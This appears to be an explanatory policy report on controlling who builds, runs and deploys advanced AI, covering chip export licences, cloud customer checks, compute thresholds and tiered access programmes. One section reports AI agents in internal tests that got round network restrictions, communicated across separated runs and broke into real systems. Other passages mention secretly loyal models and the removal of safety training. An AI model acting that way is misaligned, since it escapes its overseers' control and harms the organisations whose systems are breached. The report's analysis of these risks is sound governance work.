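# Governing who operates advanced AI systems: access, organisations, licences and hardware

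## Where an AI system can be controlled, from chips to deployment decisions

Advanced AI systems are computer programs that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, and many more people and organisations use them. Governing who operates these systems means determining who may build them, who may run them, and who decides whether to release them to the public or use them inside a company. Governments already do part of this by restricting the sale of computer chips, and companies do another part by choosing their customers.

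Every advanced AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. RAND, a US research organisation, calls these numbers the model's weights and describes them as the part that encodes its core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. This computing power is usually called "compute", and engineers count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The organisation that trains a model is its developer. An operator is any person or organisation that runs an AI system and decides its purpose, so a developer that uses its own model is also an operator.

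### One model, from the chip order to the end user

A company training a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips and has few places to buy them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts one firm's share of AI accelerators, the chips used for this work, at 86%. The seller can refuse an order, and so can a government that requires an export licence. The two do not always agree. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026 although the US government had approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

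Most AI developers rent time on chips in data centres owned by cloud companies, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The three largest cloud companies hold 63% of that market. A cloud company can ask who its customers are and what they will use the machines for, a practice known as customer verification, and it can refuse them or cut off their access later. Chinese companies that could not legally buy leading Nvidia processors could still rent time on them abroad. A new US export rule was intended to close this gap, as TechSpot reported in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

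Training comes next. The model starts with random weights and no abilities, and the weights change as it processes enormous amounts of data. At this stage the company's leadership has most of the power to refuse to go ahead, though the data centre's owner could withdraw and a state could require a licence. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate how licences might work. Microsoft would need one for the data centres, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model in them and a third before offering it to customers. Smith would start licensing this early because thieves could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before anyone had decided to release it.

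The finished weights are files that anyone with access can copy, and the security staff are the people who can refuse that access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an example laboratory that limits how much data an employee's device can send out, requires several people to approve access to the most sensitive assets, and issues hardware security keys. Its defences are planned for non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, not for skilled insiders or state intelligence services. The knowledge of how to build a good model is even harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and what its staff remember.

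A company's employees will probably use a model before any customer does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version can differ a good deal from the one customers later get. Staff may run a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may let it read private code, alter experimental code or start new training runs. Internal deployment looks common. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used internally before release.

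Almost nobody outside the company can refuse at this step, because so few outsiders know what is happening. An internal model leaves none of the traces that a released one leaves in user reports, press coverage and independent tests. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that the state has no independent way to verify them.

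Release comes next, and the way a company does it determines how much control it keeps. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers use it through an application or through an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The provider can screen those requests, keep logs, close an account, and fix a fault for everyone at once. It can also give selected organisations access before the public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are released. A website that hosts the files can remove them, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere.

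This difference mattered to Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing models, when it wanted AI help reading attack logs after a break-in in July 2026. According to James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Anthropic's hosted models Fable 5 and Opus refused the work, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China. The refusals came from safeguards that Anthropic had presumably built to stop attackers.

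Suppose, finally, that an insurer buys access to the hosted model and uses it to process claims. The insurer is now a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations. It decides which records and tools the system can reach, and it can switch the system off. The European Union's AI Act accordingly gives separate duties to the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some protections, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably in the model itself than in each product built on it. The insurer's employee, who is the end user, can ignore the system's output, but a person whose claim the system rejects cannot. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls this person the recipient and observes that no single entity controls the whole chain.

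A single company can control several stages of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. When one firm controls several stages, the same managers make several of the decisions, so there are fewer points at which someone could independently refuse than a diagram of the chain would suggest.

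### Building, running and deciding

"Having" an advanced AI system can mean being able to build it, being able to run it, or having the authority to decide on its release or use. Building a leading model takes skilled people, data, a very large stock of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Running it takes the weights and much less compute. Sastry and colleagues stress that a single copy needs relatively little compute, which makes it extremely hard to detect which computers are running one. Serving millions of customers takes much more, and by 2024 running models already used more of the world's AI compute than training them. Deciding to release a model requires a position in an organisation but no compute.

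The powers to build, run and release a model often belong to different people. A thief with a copy of the weights can run a model he could never have built. A cloud company can let a customer run a model, or stop them, without having any say in whether the developer publishes the weights. An engineer may work with the newest internal model every day without the authority to release it. A company's decision to publish weights permanently gives everyone with suitable machines the ability to run the model. Governments can also claim a part in that decision, as the US government began to do in June 2026.

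Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Say No?* that the ability to check a system belongs to yet another group. Outside evaluators can examine a model and publish a warning, but at most laboratories they cannot stop anything. The researchers argue that anyone who claims the power to stop a system should have used that power or tested it under independent observation. By that demanding standard, many of the powers of refusal described above are only formal until someone uses or tests them.

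### Five routes to harm

Which control matters depends on how the harm would come about.

A hostile state or an unauthorised group may build its own system. American companies' vetting of customers, however careful, does not affect such a builder, because it is not a customer. It needs know-how and either chips or rented time on them, so the relevant controls are those on hardware, cloud services and the leakage of techniques. Know-how can partly replace hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that occupies 10,000 chips would need only about 3,500 of the same chips a year later. A limit on chips therefore has to tighten over time to keep the same capability out of reach.

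An outsider needs only an account to misuse a hosted model for fraud, a cyberattack or help with a weapon, so rules on chip sales do not prevent this kind of misuse. The provider can act against it by verifying customers, filtering requests, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. These measures can be evaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attempts to get round safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. The measures also depend on users having to go through the provider to reach the model, which they do not have to do if the weights are public.

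Theft of the weights produces much the same situation without anyone choosing it. The thief can run the model without the provider's filters and logs, and without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. Security has to prevent the theft, because afterwards little can be done except deny the thief compute, and running a few copies does not take much. As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, but a careful thief would keep the theft secret. States are also trying to gain inside access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how they recruit employees of US technology companies and place their own people in remote jobs by deception.

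Vetting, locked servers and export licences are meant to keep out people who lack permission, but the leaders of an AI company, or of a government that uses its systems, already have permission. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how such leaders might abuse systems they lawfully hold. A chief executive could order the creation of models secretly loyal to one person, or reserve the strongest capabilities for a small group. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers who might disobey with AI systems that would obey. The argument is a forecast about AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and there are no past cases to support it. The paper recommends some distinctive controls: audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and access for several independent parties. The last of these conflicts with the usual advice for preventing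 theft, which is to reduce the number of people who can reach the model weights. A company that follows that advice strictly may end up concentrating access in the kind of small group the paper warns about.

In the remaining route, an organisation with no malicious intent deploys a system carelessly and loses control of it, as happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) were taking part in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests when they got round network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Nobody was directing their individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of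 its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. An export licence or a customer check would not have helped in any of these cases, since the operator was a lawful developer with its own model. Containment and monitoring might have helped, along with someone who had both the information and the authority to stop the tests.

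### The question in dispute

Few people argue for only one kind of control. Sastry and colleagues, who make the case for governing compute, expect any regime for frontier AI to include rules on deployment, but argue that these rules are not enough alone because copied, stolen and internally used models can escape them. The dispute is about whether controls on people, organisations and deployment decisions do more for safety than controls on chips and data centres. There are five main positions.

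- Those who would control hardware first hold that chips are the one ingredient of AI that a government can count, track and withhold, so limits on chips should come before everything else.
- Those who would control access to the model hold that harm depends on who uses the most capable models and for what, so providers should check their users and widen access step by step.
- Those who would govern the organisation hold that the main risks arise from how a developer secures, tests and uses its own systems, so the law should attach to the company as a whole.
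- Supporters of licensing hold that decisions of this weight belong to the state, which should be able to set conditions in advance and withdraw permission when a company breaks them.
- Opponents of gatekeepers hold that whoever gains the power to choose the operators of advanced AI will sooner or later misuse it, so broad access is safer than a short list of approved hands.

Part of the disagreement is about values, above all how far to trust companies and states with power. But much of it is about facts: whether hardware still limits who can build and run dangerous systems, whether access controls keep out the people they target, whether companies hold back when doing so is against their interests, and whether a government can decide fairly who gets access.

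## The case for controlling hardware first

Rules about how to train, test or release a model work on people who obey the law or whom a court can punish. They do not work on a hostile government, and a company that hides its work may escape them too. Advocates of controlling hardware first think chip controls avoid this problem, because they require cooperation only from the suppliers of whoever is building a dangerous system, not from the builder. If the few firms that make advanced chips and the firms that rent them out all refuse to serve a builder, it cannot train a frontier model.

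Sastry and colleagues set out this case at length in 2024. The nineteen authors, from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, disagreed about which controls would be desirable, so they describe what a government could do with compute without recommending what it should do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, by contrast, call in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) for governments to build the means to halt the largest training runs anywhere in the world.

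### Four properties of chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and chips. Anyone who has the data or algorithms can easily copy them, so a government that wants to keep them from someone has to guard every copy. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a customer by blocking delivery. Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of AI chips. The chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and they come from a concentrated supply chain.

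Training a frontier model is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, usually in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Ten thousand chips drawing 700 watts each need seven megawatts before any cooling, roughly the consumption of several thousand homes. Chips are excludable because a seller can keep them from a particular buyer by not delivering them. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them, look up how many operations each performs per second, and work out the most that they could compute in a month. The supply chain is concentrated in a small number of firms that dominate chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits, and production cannot quickly expand or move elsewhere.

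The case depends heavily on the last property. If a hundred firms in thirty countries made AI chips, a buyer refused by one would go to another. And none of the four properties would matter if developers could do without large amounts of compute. So far they have wanted more and more of it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on large clusters would miss some specialised models that have impressive abilities but take far less compute than frontier models, and that a military one could be dangerous. They still favour leaving small-scale computing alone, because monitoring everybody's computers would intrude too much on privacy.

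### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

A government that controls chips can see what developers are doing, influence who builds what, and enforce its rules. Sastry and colleagues call these visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is the least contentious reason to control hardware first. A state that knows where the large computing clusters are can estimate which organisations could train a frontier model this year and ask them about their plans. Every other kind of regulator would want this information too. For example, an agency that licenses AI companies must first know which companies to license.

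Allocation means changing which systems get built, when, and by whom. Governments already do a little of this when they subsidise computing time for researchers outside the big technology companies. Several governments could also pool chips in a joint project, or restrict supply to slow the whole field. Whoever allocates chips gains a great deal of power, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposals.

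Hardware controls are supposed to make enforcement possible when rules about conduct fail. A regulator could order a cloud company to cut off a developer that breaks the law. It could also require several parties to consent before a cluster can start a risky training run, so that no executive could start one alone.

### Export licences

The export licence is the instrument with the longest record. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required licences for sales of advanced chips to China. The exporter applies, and the bureau can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions.

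In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide in tiers and covered some model weights as well as chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

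In the meantime the government had reopened part of the Chinese market. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January and changed how the bureau judges licence applications. Under its conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers. The recipient must also screen its own users so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over the internet.

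The US government licensed 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, although both companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. Few of the chips had arrived by July, when a Commerce Department official put deliveries at a "very small quantity", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Deccan Chronicle reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them.

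Congress may now limit the administration's discretion over chip exports. Faisal reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, which China can buy under licence. None of the bills had become law by 4 December. Chow reports that Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

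This history shows that the United States can withhold chips, which supports part of the hardware argument. But it also weakens the argument, because export controls work only while the government wants to exclude the buyer, and the US government has changed its position on China more than once in two years. A licensing officer who approves chips for Tencent and refuses them to another buyer is also judging an operator, so even the simplest hardware control involves deciding who may run advanced AI.

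### Registries and location checks

A licence governs the sale of a chip, but the buyer may later move or resell it. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss an international registry of AI chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a documented chain of custody for each chip, from factory to final user. A registry records where a chip should be, but someone still has to check whether it is there.

The Chip Security Act, another of the bills before Congress, would require a way to check where chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the method could be inspection of data centres, statements by the companies, or signals from the chips. Company statements are an odd choice for a hardware control, which is meant to avoid relying on the word of whoever holds the chips. Signals are more demanding,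 and one way to use them is to time a chip's reply to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

The industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. There is still little evidence on whether such checks would hold up against determined smugglers.

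### Compute thresholds

Counting chips also helps a government decide which training runs to scrutinise. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a developer takes on extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, above which developers had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

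The calculation is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × time in seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second if it ran at 40% of its peak. It would fall short of its peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day run would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the European threshold, which the run would cross on its 29th day, but less than a third of the old American threshold, which the same cluster would need about 289 days to reach.

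The 40% is a guess, and an outsider would have to take the developer's word for the true figure or read the machine logs. But an inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates can still calculate an upper limit. Even at full speed, 10,000 of these chips could not have performed more than 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days. The inspector can therefore be certain, without trusting the developer, that they did not cross 10²⁶, and few other facts about an AI company can be checked this way.

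By the same calculation, if all 879,000 chips approved under the Chinese export licences had arrived, and each had matched the chip in this example, together they could have performed 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. Their owners are separate companies and would not have run them as one machine, but licensing on this scale does not keep a country's developers below either threshold.

Al Ramiah and colleagues defend counting training operations on the grounds that tests of dangerous capabilities can find only the dangers somebody thought to test for. Tests also require a model to test, whereas the size of a planned training run is known before it starts. They accept that compute is an indirect measure of risk, and that any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute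 needed for a given performance halved every eight months for earlier language models. If that rate continues, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ within a year to catch the same capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the threshold whenever a new model matched the previous best on broad tests with less compute. The European Commission can already update the Act's threshold without going back to the full Parliament. Those who would regulate the whole company think that even an up-to-date threshold is a poor legal trigger.

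### A pause that rests on compute

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone in the world from training a model with more than a set amount of compute until governments decided that it was safe to continue. They cite a forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, and they want the system ready before then.

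Some of these controls would be built into the chips. A chip might stop working after a certain number of operations unless its owner obtained a new licence code, which a regulator could withhold. Or it might exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that nobody could join a hundred thousand of them into one training cluster. Authorities would also track chips and key materials through the supply chain, check buyers' identities, and limit how many advanced chips manufacturers produce. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to income tax, in which legislators decide what is taxable, employers withhold the money before workers receive it, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. They model the international version on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

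If it worked, the proposed pause mechanism would leave a determined laboratory with chips that could not carry out a large training run, whereas a law alone would let it weigh the penalty against the prize. But Al Ramiah and colleagues insist that changes to hardware, tracking and law must all be in place together, and at present they are not. Some of the hardware mechanisms still need research, chips already in data centres would lack them, and the countries that matter most would have to agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the political will for this exists, but they argue that there are credible points of intervention and that governments should start building on them now.

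### What the chips are for

The obvious objection to all these controls is that regulators cannot tell from a chip what its user will do with it. The same hardware can train a model to design medicines or to break into power stations. Export licences depend largely on the buyer's country, and thresholds depend on the size of the training run, so a threshold can cover a careful developer with a large cluster but miss a reckless one with a smaller cluster.

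Supporters of hardware controls reply that most developers rent their chips, and that the cloud company can find out who its customers are. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare cloud companies with banks, which must identify their customers and stop suspect payments, and with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. They give cloud companies four roles:

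- As securers, they protect the models in their data centres from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they log who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model to its maker after an incident.
- As verifiers, they confirm a customer's identity and check some of what it reports, such as whether a training run crossed a legal threshold.
- As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules or lack a required licence.

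Heim and colleagues think that, without reading its customers' files, a cloud company could probably use billing records and basic data on how the machines are running to tell a large training run from the everyday use of a finished model, and to measure how much compute it took. The company could not see what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities, unless it had direct access to the customer's code and data. With more research, "confidential computing" might let customers prove such things without disclosing anything else. This only partly answers the objection. A cloud company can know who is training a model and how large the model is, but it has to infer the purpose from the customer's identity and answers to its questions, much as a bank does.

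Order 14110 had begun to write some of this into American policy by directing cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. A stronger version came through export law in November 2026. Until then, renting computing power had been a legal way round the chip controls because, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS (2026) said the new rule would bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

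The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere, but it exempts many US-owned buyers. Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, is based in Singapore (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*).

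"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. A Chinese company with sole use of all 750, at 40% utilisation, would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach the old American one. The limit is therefore tight if the aim is to stop frontier training in rented data centres. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a single system, but a customer could apparently rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers.

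The rule lets the American government control operators through hardware, and it works because data centres need more chips. A Malaysian cloud company may have no legal duty to follow American policy on China, but it will want Nvidia's next generation of hardware, and it must know its customers to get it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.

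The control is still crude because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. It treats a Chinese hospital group the same as a Chinese weapons laboratory, and it lets through an American or European company with bad intentions. Heim and colleagues would like cloud companies to ask more searching questions, but some of the largest providers are themselves AI developers or have close ties to one. Heim and colleagues also say that the same rules must cover a company's use of its own data centres, or developers could avoid them by calling their training internal. Someone outside the company would then have to do the checking, because otherwise the company would be checking itself.

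## The case for controlling access to the model

The provider of a hosted model receives every request, whereas a cloud company has to infer what its customers use its chips for. Supporters of access controls therefore see the model itself as the decisive point of control. They want providers to keep the weights on their own machines and choose who may use which capability.

Computer security became the main test of this idea in 2026. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who has to repair them and the criminal who wants to break in. Removing the skill would take it away from both, so a provider that wants to help only the engineer has to tell them apart.

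### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named the approach in *Structured Access*. At the time, AI researchers who worried about misuse were mostly debating which code and weights to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane thought this too narrow, because a model is a tool as well as information, and a developer can let people use it without giving them weights they could copy. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

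He thinks publishing only part of the information works much less well, because no amount of it allows only good uses of a model. People know either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it however they like. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users couldn't generate any text, while others found substitute code online and could use the model without restriction.

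Structured access means controlling how users interact with a model, and it needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who may use the model, for what purposes, and which of its capabilities they may use. Some are built into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the use controls.

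Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Shevlane also suggested that developers could offer different levels of access to different kinds of user. By 2026 the largest developers had built application procedures around that suggestion.

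### One applicant's route

Penetration testers break into clients' computer systems, with their permission, to find the weak points. A small penetration testing company might want Anthropic's Claude models to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, but find that the filters on the public models keep blocking the work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what the company has to do.

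One of its administrators applies through an online portal. She shows a passport or similar photo identification, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the company's legal name, address and registration number. She then describes what her team does and how it will use Claude. Because her company has no industry accreditation, she needs further evidence:

- a business registration at least one year old,
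- public information about its testing services,
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security,
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

She also has to attest to the company's own security, including background checks on staff and logins that resist phishing.

Anthropic sorts applicants into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people in an approved organisation. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. The company in this example needs Red Team Access. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is slowing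 its reviews. Applicants who qualify for the lower tier get that access while they wait.

Approval loosens only the filters on computer security, so those on biology stay as they were. Even the highest tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference. Approval also covers only work on the approved company's own systems. A business that tests its clients' systems must apply again, to run what Anthropic calls a managed service. The business's own staff must operate the model, clients may receive only finished reports or repaired code, and a named company officer must sign off.

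Anthropic then keeps records of the company's use to check for misuse, and by default its staff review whatever the automated monitoring flags. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, but a small newcomer probably would not be. If the company gives access to more than 75 people, they all lose access until the number falls. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company that Anthropic turns down can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

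Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, an honest company could be refused access for reasons that have little to do with its conduct. One is the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, a risk that depends on the laws of the country where it operates. Another is that it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Even when applicants are vetted one by one, the decision can therefore depend on their country, as it does for export licences.

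### Three companies' programmes

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven named partners that Anthropic had chosen, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. About 150 more organisations joined in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

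The tiered programme followed in October, and every tier includes the Mythos models. In six months, access had widened from about fifty chosen organisations to any bug hunter who had a paid account, a passport and Anthropic's approval. The Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access and did not have to reapply for current models.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for organisations that do advanced testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself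 still refuses most of these requests. OpenAI therefore controls access to help with the most dangerous techniques almost entirely by deciding which organisations to admit to Red.

The value of a tier also varies by model. Under OpenAI's rules in early December, Blue users met fewer refusals with GPT-6 Sol, but they had the same safeguards as everyone else with the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Only the Red tier loosened the safeguards on those two newer models. When deciding on an application, OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

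Google's version was much shorter. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, with leading cybersecurity skills. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it went first to "a subset of cyber defenders" and that Google planned to widen the group through its Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners, including government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants' security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may give only their internal security teams access to certain restricted models, and must track how those teams use them.

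Google opened Carbon to businesses, developers and consumers on 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A subscription that included it started at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Google had therefore delayed general access to its model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking users to prove who they were before loosening the safeguards on theirs.

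In all three cases, the company selling the model decided whom to trust, but the companies have not been equally open about how they decided. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted in July that Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier restricted model, while Anthropic now publishes detailed requirements, including the age of an applicant's business registration.

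### Tiers matched to capability

Companies developed these programmes for one field and under time pressure. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a general scheme that regulators would run. It divides AI systems into three tiers:

- Tier 1, for learning, holds systems of deliberately limited ability. Anyone may use them anonymously and download the weights.
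- Tier 2, for exploration, serves research and business. Users register and identify themselves, and the conditions tighten as capability rises.
- Tier 3, for frontier systems, is open only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need. The weights stay private, and the provider logs all use.

Toh and Jain argue for keeping the weights of frontier systems private because testing a model before release reveals little about the versions that other people make from it. They cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

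A system gets a separate tier for its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the stakes in its field (*D*), and its declared use and safety record (*S*). Its overall tier is the highest of the four:

T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}

An assistant for a university laboratory might fall in Tier 2 for both its capability and its declared use, and in Tier 1 for its field, which is fairly harmless. But if it works for days at a time and orders supplies without asking anyone, that much autonomy puts it in Tier 3. Its overall tier is the highest of the four, max{2, 3, 1, 2} = 3. Under this rule, a developer cannot get a powerful system into Tier 1 by calling it educational.

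A second rule limits how widely a system may be available. Toh and Jain express access as a number *X*, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone, and require that *X* stay at or below a limit *B*. The limit falls as capability, autonomy and stakes rise, and it rises with demonstrated safety. It reaches zero at a maximum capability beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system. Toh and Jain give only the direction of these relationships and no values for *B*. A regulator would have to find those values with testing methods that they admit are still at an early stage.

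Toh and Jain would sort systems first and then decide who may have access to them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sort users and may offer the same model with different safeguards to a hospital's security team and to a student. Toh and Jain would also prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign the tiers instead of developers. Companies can assign tiers quickly, but nobody independent verifies the result, and laws are slow and coarse.

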